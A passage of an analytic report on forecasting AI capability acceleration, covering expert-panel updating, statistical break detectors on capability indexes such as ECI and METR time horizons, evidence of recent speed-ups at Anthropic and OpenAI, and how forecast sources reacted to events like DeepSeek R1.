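A panel can avoid that wait by using Nordhaus's test, which checks whether one revision predicts the next. If the panel makes a share *λ* of the justified change each time, its next revision will on average be (1 − *λ*) times its last one. In the running example, a revision of 8 points would be followed by one of 4.8 points, and the ratio of 0.6 is again the degree of rigidity. The test needs at least three surveys with the same question, and many questions to average out the effects of new events. LEAP has asked its question about AI's importance only twice.

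A positive slope doesn't explain why the average is slow. Coibion and Gorodnichenko attributed the slowness to sensible people with limited information rather than to irrationality, though *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* notes that economists have since offered several other explanations. The way to speed up a panel depends on the cause. Sending everyone a summary will fix the problem if half the experts haven't heard the news and the rest have reacted fully, but not if everyone has read the news and moved only halfway. Organizers can distinguish these cases by looking at individual answers, because only inattention leaves a large group at exactly their old number.

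### How individuals can overreact while the panel is slow

Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both individual forecasts and their average. For most of the economic series they studied, the average forecast moved too little, but the typical individual's forecast moved too much. After a forecaster raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

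Individual experts can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because they have different information. Suppose a new model is 8 ECI points better than expected, but no expert can see this directly. Each tries the model on their own work and forms an impression that is right on average but very noisy. Each should move their forecast only a quarter of the way towards that impression, but they all move 40% of the way. The average forecast therefore rises by about 3.2 points, well short of the full 8.

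An expert whose impression is +24 points raises their forecast by 9.6 points when they should raise it by 6, and one whose impression is −8 lowers theirs by 3.2 when they should lower it by 2. Both overreact, so the individual slope is negative (−3.6/9.6 = −0.375). But the average impression is 8 points, so the average forecast rises by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, which is 4.8 too few. The panel's *β* is therefore 4.8/3.2 = 1.5, as in the running example. Averaging cancels the noise in the impressions, but each expert has used only their own impression and not what the others saw.

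If these experts each learned to move the correct amount, a quarter of the way towards their own impression, the panel's average would rise by only 2 points, so better individual forecasts would make the panel slower. Letting the experts compare impressions before they revise works better, because the average of 16 impressions is reliable enough to justify moving 84% of the way towards it, or 6.7 points. This benefit disappears when all the experts rely on the same METR figure, because its error doesn't average out.

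Economists disagree about how common individual overreaction is. In 2018 Jeff Fuhrer examined professional forecasters in the US and Europe and American consumers, and found that individuals also reacted too little. Part of the disagreement could come from careless answers. If somebody enters a number that is 5 points too high, the mistake adds 5 points to their revision and subtracts 5 from their forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast), so it looks like overreaction. In Wave 8, individuals made large changes in both directions, but the average changed little. This fits Bordalo and colleagues' account, but people who were unsure how to use an abstract ten-level scale would have produced the same pattern.

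### Experts who publish their own revisions

Some experts revise their forecasts in public without waiting for a survey, as the AI Futures Project has done repeatedly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The causes he and his colleagues listed included results for three new models, a shorter doubling time, and how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. Because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a system would need, from three years to one.

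The group planned quarterly updates, but other projects delayed the next one until 16 August, 136 days after the April update. That update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reported only slightly shorter timelines. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing a speedup that large. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put a 50% chance in August on AI replacing human AI researchers before 2029. In November, all of them expected this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

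The group has revised its forecasts three times since December, each time towards earlier dates. A forecaster who reacts too slowly to news would also keep revising in the same direction. But three revisions are too few to show that the group is reacting too slowly, especially since the milestones and the model changed along the way.

Individual authors can publish quickly after important news:

| Author | News | Days until published reaction |
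|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | METR's Anthropic assessment, 5 November | 4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | METR's Anthropic assessment, 5 November | 5 |
| Davidson | METR's Anthropic assessment, 5 November | 7 |
| Cotra | METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February | 13 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February | 41 |

Cotra made her forecasts for all of 2026 on 14 January. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative", even though the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

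These authors are a poor substitute for a panel because they chose when to write. Mowshowitz observed that the November assessment had moved many people towards shorter timelines, but people who saw no reason to change their minds had little reason to write about it. A survey of fixed members would also include them. Quick reactions also differ in size. Davidson strongly revised his view of how soon AI would automate AI research, but only moderately revised the chance that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, and was less bullish about that than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. An auditor would get a different updating coefficient for everybody else depending on which reaction was the benchmark.

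### What panels offer that faster sources lack

A price or crowd median of 20% gives no clue to what would change it. Written reasons can, as Davidson's post shows. He divided the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three stages: better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The November assessment made him think the first stage was much stronger, but he still thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could later slow the second. Someone running an early-warning system therefore knows which news should prompt the next update, such as evidence on whether labs are short of computing power.

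Panels can collect reasons like these from many people at once. In the survey of late 2025, some participants attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue without hiring. Two people with the same forecast but opposite reasons should react differently to a fall in AI share prices, and only their written answers would show that their reasons differ.

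Panels also show how far experts disagree. The median expert's forecast of 33% on the hard programming test by 2030 looked very wrong once GPT-5.2 had reached that score, but a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60%. An official who saw only the median would have missed that well-informed people already took much faster progress seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and examine their views on other topics, which could make the spread of forecasts even more useful.

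Panels also suit long-range questions, because nobody has to tie up money for decades. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. For this question, it has arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists, so a panel can also settle a question that has no agreed measurement. A change in these dates is too slow a signal to trigger an alarm, but it can affect how much a government spends on building a warning system.

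### Making a panel faster

Organisers can send a short survey right after a shock instead of waiting for the next wave. They should write down the trigger beforehand, such as a METR figure at least 1.5 times the previous record, or a confirmed incident above a stated level of damage. Otherwise they will tend to ask only when they are alarmed themselves. The survey must also reuse the exact wording of questions the panel has answered before.

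Asking all 339 experts every time news breaks would tire them out. A standby group of 30, drawn at random and replaced monthly, would put each expert on duty about one month in eleven. Suppose 20 of the 30 reply within two days, and the changes in their forecasts vary by about 10 percentage points around the average change. The average change then has a typical error of 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a move from 10% to 18%. The organisers have to compare each expert's new answer with that expert's earlier one. Comparing 20 people with 20 different people, whose forecasts typically vary by 20 points, would give an error of 6.3 points and could hide the same move.

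If a questionnaire arrives only after bad news, experts can also infer from the timing what answer is expected. Organisers can reduce this problem by sending the same questions on a few randomly chosen quiet days. Those responses would show how much forecasts change when nothing has happened.

A standby group could cut the calendar delay from 170 days to about three, but its members may still be reluctant to change their forecasts. If their forecast rose from 10% to 19%, and their coefficient (the share of the warranted change they make) was known to be 0.45, dividing the change by 0.45 would give the correct forecast of 30%. If the coefficient was really 0.9, the correct forecast would be 20%, but the same correction would still give 30% and trigger a false alarm at a 25% threshold. The correction also more than doubles the sampling error. A panel needs to measure its own coefficient because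 it isn't safe to borrow the economists' figure.

Forecasters can prepare for possible news by making conditional forecasts before it arrives. On 20 April, LEAP could have asked its panellists for the chance of a serious AI incident within a year if, by the next survey, the record 80% time horizon was still below two hours, had reached two to three hours, or had passed three. On 8 May, the organisers could have published the average answer for a horizon above three hours within an hour of the news. That figure would probably have been too low, because people tend to treat hypothetical evidence as weaker than real evidence. The standby group's answers should replace such a figure a few days later.

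Nobody can write a question for every possible shock, but a simulation can supply conditional forecasts for those left out. In November, Lifland and colleagues took the simulated futures from their existing model and kept only those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by that month. The median date for replacing human AI researchers was then February 2027. When they also required the speedup to be only 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later, because this condition ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

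The method is quick, but here it relied on a small and untested part of the model. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures would have matched the news, even in the most aggressive version. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and in the same post it discussed why its model had been wrong. When so few simulated futures match the news, organisers should consult the standby group straight away and ask its members for their reasons as well as their numbers.

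## Statistical models of capability trends

Fitting a trend to the data avoids the delay caused by experts' reluctance to revise their forecasts, because the trend can be updated with each new measurement. But when progress speeds up, a line fitted to the whole record stays near the old pace for months because the old data outnumber the new. Forecasters therefore need to test whether the trend itself has changed. Such changes can be identified late. For three accelerations since 2024, outside researchers published their first estimates 9 to 13 months after the apparent start of each.

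### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A test for acceleration needs a measure that rises steadily when ability rises steadily, and the score on a single benchmark does not. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope *α* is high if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model answer many more of them.

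Suppose the best model's capability grows by 0.55 units every year, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. The best score in five successive years might be 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. Someone watching that benchmark would see progress suddenly speed up and then stall, although capability grew at a constant rate.

The curve also lets the ECI compare models tested on different benchmarks. If one model scores 82% on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 3, its capability is about 1.5. If another scores 27% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 2, its capability is about 2.0, so the second model ranks higher despite its lower score.

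Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results, because the method depends on different models having taken the same benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so they anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses the same kind of scale with larger numbers, and one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is roughly 24 ECI points.

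The fit doesn't use release dates, so a bend in the resulting trend can't come from an assumption about time. The choice of benchmarks could still produce one. Claude models do better than the method predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so adding more coding tests would raise their scores. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

The scores are least certain at the frontier, where an acceleration would first appear. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so their difficulty is hard to estimate, and later results can change the scores of models released months earlier. In an early version of the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 speed-up, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the version Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. GPT-5.2's score had risen by 1.3 points, which is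 about five weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Anyone who later audits an alarm needs the data as they stood on the day, so a builder should save a copy with every forecast.

Even so, a simple extrapolation on this scale has held up well. In November 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They also fitted a formula that converts capability into a 50% time horizon in minutes:

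time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in August 2025. Fifteen months at the estimated pace would give 3.34, which the formula converts to a time horizon of 38 hours, or 24 to 66 hours given the uncertainty in the pace. By November 2026, the newest models' horizon was about a human work week. Some of this agreement may be luck, because METR had changed its tasks and the formula was based on much shorter horizons. The projection was still closer than Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, which she made two months after the paper came out.

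### A detector with one breakpoint

A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes slope. Ho and colleagues built a detector that looks for one among frontier models, those that set a record when they came out:

1. Fit a line that may change slope once, and choose the date of the change that fits the data best.
2. Divide the slope after that date by the slope before it.
3. Report an acceleration if the ratio is above a threshold.

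Researchers tested the detector on simulated records. In each simulation, capability rose at a steady rate and then suddenly sped up, while benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. The detector received only the resulting scores. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. An eightfold increase in noise, from half the moderate level to four times that level, made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection, which surprised the researchers.

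Ho and colleagues then simulated records with no acceleration. The detector still reported one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never misses a real doubling of the pace, it is therefore at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely to report one when the pace has doubled as when it has not. A forecaster who gave a doubling a 10% chance beforehand should raise that only to about 23% after an alarm. They recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations, which people then investigate with other evidence.

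The false alarms arise partly because the method searches many candidate dates for the best one, and any of them could look like a break by chance. With ten independent dates, each with a 5% chance of looking like a break, at least one would do so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real candidate dates overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but a threshold strict enough for one date chosen beforehand is too lenient for a search.

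The other problem is that the line after a recent break is fitted to very few models. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. Their scores scatter by about 1.2 points around a trend of 14 points a year. A slope fitted to three such models has a typical error of 5.6 points a year, so it could easily fall anywhere from 3 to 25 even if the trend hasn't changed. With five models, which take about seven months to appear, the typical error falls to 2.5. A detection delay of two to three months is therefore optimistic for the real index unless the builder accepts many false alarms. Ho and colleagues call their detector *ad hoc* and suggest borrowing methods from sequential testing, the field that CUSUM comes from.

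### The acceleration of 2024

In the real data, the detector placed the break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. The alarm required a ratio of 2, so it would not have gone off for the largest change in the data.

Random error can put an estimate just below 2, like the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, even if the pace really has doubled. Someone who wants to catch doublings should set the threshold lower, perhaps at 1.5, and limit false alarms by requiring more data.

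Other analyses of the same period gave different ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|
| Frontier capability before and after April 2024 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.95 |
| Time horizons doubling every 4 months instead of 7 (also in Ho and colleagues) | 1.75 |
| Time horizons before and after October 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.4 |
| Trend of reasoning models against earlier models, data of September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 2.2 |

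The last figure is the ratio of the slopes of Epoch AI's two published trend lines, 14.2 and 6.4 ECI points a year. All four analyses found that progress had sped up, but only one would have triggered an alarm set at a twofold speedup.

METR noticed the change before Epoch AI did. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, METR's original March 2025 report noted that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. This was speculative because it rested on only six data points. In the update, the estimated doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months. METR's first, tentative report came 11 months after Epoch AI's breakpoint, the detector's result came after 19 months, and a broader comparison of curves came after two years. A forecaster who waited for confirmation would have missed most of the period when the news was useful.

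The date of the break is also doubtful, because the first reasoning models appeared five months later, in September 2024. The shape of the fitted line may be responsible. Reasoning models brought a jump in ability as well as a faster rate, and a line whose two parts must join can only approximate a jump by steepening early. On Epoch AI's trend lines, reasoning models began 4.7 ECI points above the older trend. Their steeper line, extended backwards, meets the older one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A builder who wants to link a break to its cause should allow the fitted line to jump.

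Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison tested eight curves: a single straight line, a line with at most one break, a curve that gave reasoning models a separate line, and five curves that steepen continuously, from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Any curve with enough free parameters can fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It then left out individual observations to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

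The separate line performed best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate of growth. Curves that closely match each other over the last two years can give very different predictions for the next year. A forecaster who publishes only the best performer's prediction will appear more certain than the evidence allows.

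A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure, which comes from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused on such conditions in recent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and this could explain why progress on the benchmark did not speed up. The analysis may also have missed a real break in the trend, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. An alarm built on them detects faster progress at checkable tasks, but it may be wrong about dangers that depend on other skills.

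### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also rests on a comparison of slopes, this time using the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR examined the data for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

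The measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and the data included unreleased Anthropic models. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
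| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only random error and assumes the main analysis is correct. Other analysis choices give a wider range that extends down to 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

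Public scores give weaker evidence of acceleration. A straight line through the Anthropic models that raised the company's own ECI record, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, rises by about 13 points a year. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rise is about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Without Claude Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.2. In the summer, a forecaster with only these data could have suspected an acceleration but not established one.

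dprkay, whose redrawn charts supported a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately faster rate, noticed another difficulty. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, each pair contains less information than two separate models would, and an analysis that treats them as independent will produce too narrow an interval.

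Outsiders can't resolve these questions, because the AECI chart is only a small part of what METR saw. METR published a list of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even with full disclosure, readers might have been left with a wide range of possible answers.

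The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Cotra started from the estimate that doubling the overall pace would require software progress to be about two to three times as fast. If software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of the work, so research work would have to increase four- to ninefold (2² to 3²). Cotra raised this to perhaps tenfold, because each new idea takes more work than the last. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

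The closeness of ten and twelve makes the AI explanation more believable, but it is weak evidence. Cotra's figure is very uncertain and depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, and the staff reports are people's impressions of their own productivity.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) offers a different explanation. In this account, the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no similar change until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas two doublings across the whole frontier would have made progress four times as fast as at first. Anthropic's change might then be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier.

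Epoch AI's data fit this account in one respect, because the frontier of all public models followed a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no second bend. By 1 September, no public model had beaten Claude Fable 5's record, and the frontier was almost three points below the trend. But public models are weak evidence about work inside Anthropic, and METR gave 80% to AI after seeing evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen.

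The explanations lead to different forecasts. After a one-off improvement in training, Anthropic's models should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, the line should keep getting steeper. A forecaster can weight both possibilities now and adjust the weights as new models come out.

### A sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Companies have another series that outsiders rarely see, their models' pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. If *p* is always 25%, the loss is 1.39, and if it is always 50%, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which gives 4 and 2 in these examples. It is the number of equally likely tokens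 that would be as hard to choose between. Loss is therefore the same as log-perplexity.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one breakpoint to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

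Staff at OpenAI could have seen this as it happened. Outsiders learned of it about nine months after the estimated break, and better statistics could not have made up for the missing data.

It's harder to say what the break means for a forecast of AI ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose by 27 points between those two models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a closer comparison. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. An alarm based only on OpenAI's loss would have missed the whole acceleration of 2024.

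The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend and the broad indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note METR published on 5 December about this mismatch between loss and two indexes, the ECI and METR's own MCI. METR suggests that models differ in how well they make use of additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a benchmark question. If newer models gained less from those extra tokens than older ones did, for example, loss could improve greatly while benchmark scores rose at an ordinary rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews notes of this type less thoroughly than its research reports.

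Measurement error could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so the average loss changes even if the model is no better. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the break. A tokenizer change in 2024 would distort the early part of the record more than the fall since February 2026.

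### Automated research or a backlog

If the break is real, it may have happened because AI now does much of the research that improves pretraining. Mowshowitz read the record as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues instead that two years of ordinary human progress arrived at once. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all its accumulated improvements using computing power that was already available. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it.

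The timing supports gw, since Spud appeared close to the breakpoint. A backlog would also exaggerate the ratio of seven, because it would make progress unusually slow in the earlier years and unusually fast in the later months. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year. The rate since February is between three and four times that average, which is still a large change. But the average includes the fast months, so it doesn't show how quickly the loss would have fallen without the earlier problems.

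If the backlog was the main cause, the loss should soon return to a slower decline as the backlog runs out. The loss would fall by another 0.078 in the next six months at the new rate, but by only 0.011 at the old rate, so two or three more models might be enough to tell whether the decline has slowed. Figures from companies that had no such trouble with pretraining would help sooner. Kaplan's article of 4 December contains Anthropic's loss curve, which makes that comparison possible for one other company. Because the companies use different text and tokenizers, each curve can be compared only with its own past.

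Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit that companies agree not to cross until they have better safeguards, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica adds two problems from the same article. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

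Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and this matters just as much for an early-warning forecast. The bad incentives matter less as long as a company faces no consequences for its loss figure. Once the figure can trigger government action, the company has a reason to choose text or training methods that make the figure look better. A forecast builder should therefore use loss as early evidence about models still in training, and wait for capability tests before treating it as evidence about what a finished model can do.

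### Choosing the series and the break

Different things delayed the three findings:

| Acceleration | Estimated start | First outside estimate | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models from all developers | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months | Few data points |
| Anthropic's models | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months | Access to internal data |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months | Disclosure |

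Better detection methods would have helped most with the first case. In the other two, a builder would have gained more if the companies had agreed to publish a few figures every month.

Which data series to watch depends on the harm the warning is about. A warning about what the public can already do with AI should use public models from all developers. A warning about automated research inside a company needs that company's internal models, because a frontier made up of all developers can hide a change at one of them. When OpenAI led the index, its trend was almost the same as the frontier's, so the frontier would not have shown Anthropic's acceleration until Anthropic's models caught up. It's worth running the test on each leading company separately, but more tests bring more false alarms. With four companies and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is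 up to 20%.

If a trend includes all models, a year with many small, cheap ones would make progress look slow, because they are not meant to set records. Using only record-setting models avoids this but introduces a bias, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to count as a record. Companies that release models more often will also set small records more often, which can look like faster progress. To check for such effects, Epoch AI repeated its comparison with all the main numbered releases from three companies, and with daily values filled in between records, and its main conclusions held. An apparent break that disappears under one of these changes should not trigger an alarm by itself.

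A rule for detecting a break in the trend that looks only at the best estimate treats a speed-up of 1.95 the same whether it comes from two years of data or two months. A better rule requires the lower end of the interval to exceed some value that matters. METR's interval for Anthropic began at 1.5, so a rule that required 95% confidence in a speed-up of at least 1.4 would have issued a warning, while one that required a best estimate above 2 would not. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold in July, which suggests that failing to warn would have been the worse error. The outcome also depends on which analyses the rule uses. METR's full range across analysis choices began at 1.1, so even the first rule would not have issued a warning if the lowest result had to pass. Builders should therefore decide beforehand which analyses count.

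The hardest mistake to avoid is choosing the break after looking at the data. Someone who notices a steep stretch in a chart, puts the breakpoint at its start and then tests the slope will nearly always find an acceleration. A builder can guard against this by fixing the procedure first:

1. Write down the series, the set of models, the threshold and the minimum number of models after a break, and publish them with a date.
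2. Take the date of a suspected break from an outside event, such as a new training method, or let the program search for it, but say which.
3. Run the entire procedure, including any search, on simulated records with no break, and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.
4. Confirm a suspected break only with models released after someone first reported it.

The third step matters because the usual formulas for statistical significance assume a break date fixed in advance. The fourth step takes several months, so forecasters should not wait for it before updating the forecast. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the ECI trend has doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the expected gain over six months is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.8 points. The forecaster can revise this estimate with every new model, long before anyone declares a break.

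Epoch AI's September update can serve as a test of this kind. It extends the trend from June 2026 and gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time if the trend has not changed. For 31 December, the trend is at 169.9 and the range runs from 166.2 to 176.3. If the pace had doubled in June, the frontier would reach about 178 by that date, above the range. A model on the doubled trend would first exceed the range after about five months, roughly twice as long as the detector took in its simulations. However, if the pace had not changed, only about one new record in twenty should land above the range by chance.

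## How the sources moved after four AI shocks

Comparing how the sources reacted to the same AI news is harder than studying each one alone, because few had a relevant forecast open when the news came. Four events show how uneven the coverage is: the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a breach at OpenAI in July 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

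If a source had no forecast that the news could have moved, a builder should count that gap in coverage against it. Other sources may have a dated history that still needs checking, so their absence from the comparison is not evidence that they were slow to react.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model with downloadable weights that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at the time. The clearest reaction was in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

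| Date in 2025 | News | Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | US markets closed for a holiday |
| 21 to 24 January | OpenAI and its partners announce data centres costing up to $500 billion | Ends the week higher than before the release |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's US download chart | Falls 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion |
| 28 January | No comparable news | Rises 9% |
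| Third week of February | | Close to its level before the fall |

The lag was seven days from the release, or four full trading days. The model and the paper describing it were public throughout, so investors were not waiting for a disclosure. DeepSeek had published the low training cost that alarmed many of them with its previous model, V3, in late December, which makes the lag for that figure about a month.

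The rebound on 28 January recovered about 44% of the previous day's loss. If the price that evening was right, the justified fall was 9.5%, and the first move was 1.8 times as large as it should have been. By the same benchmark, the coefficient was zero or less throughout the previous week, so the source underreacted to the news and then overreacted to it within five trading days.

But that benchmark is weak. Microsoft and Meta reaffirmed their spending plans on 29 January, and by February Nvidia's share price reflected much besides R1. A cheap, capable model could also reduce the chips needed for each task or increase the number of tasks people give to AI. A fall in Nvidia's price reflected how investors weighed these two effects, and it didn't measure the probability that Chinese models would catch up.

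Forecasts of Chinese capability would have been more useful to a warning system, but several sources had no such forecasts to revise. AI Impacts had last surveyed researchers in October 2023, and LEAP did not begin until the summer of 2025. METR introduced its time horizon in March 2025, and the method behind the ECI came out later that year. Metaculus and the prediction markets were already running, and their question histories could still show whether forecasts about Chinese models changed on 20 January, on 27 January or not at all.

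### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April, and METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for the model on 8 May. For about a month, forecasters had Anthropic's own results but no independent measurement.

During that month, Todd predicted METR's figure using Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had correlated well with earlier time horizons. He predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and 6 hours at 80%. METR's test couldn't confirm the 50% prediction because its longest task was 30 hours. The 80% prediction was about twice the measured result. It implied two doublings from the previous record of 1.5 hours, and METR found one.

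LEAP's median expert erred in the opposite direction, and the May figure almost reached that expert's forecast for the end of December. Combining the two would have worked better than using either alone, but we can't tell from one model whether that would work again.

Todd hardly changed his view of the trend, despite the high estimate for this model, because a single data point has little effect on a fitted line. The size of the effect is easy to work out. On Anthropic's index, Mythos was about six months of progress in two, which is four months ahead of schedule. On a trend of 14 ECI points a year, that is a surprise of about 4.7 points. If it is the last of 13 evenly spaced models on a straight line, it changes the slope by

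6 / (13 × 14) × 4.7 ≈ 0.15 points per model.

With a new record every seven and a half weeks, the trend rises from 14 points a year to about 15. So a forecaster could raise the estimate for Mythos a lot and the forecast for later models only slightly, without contradiction.

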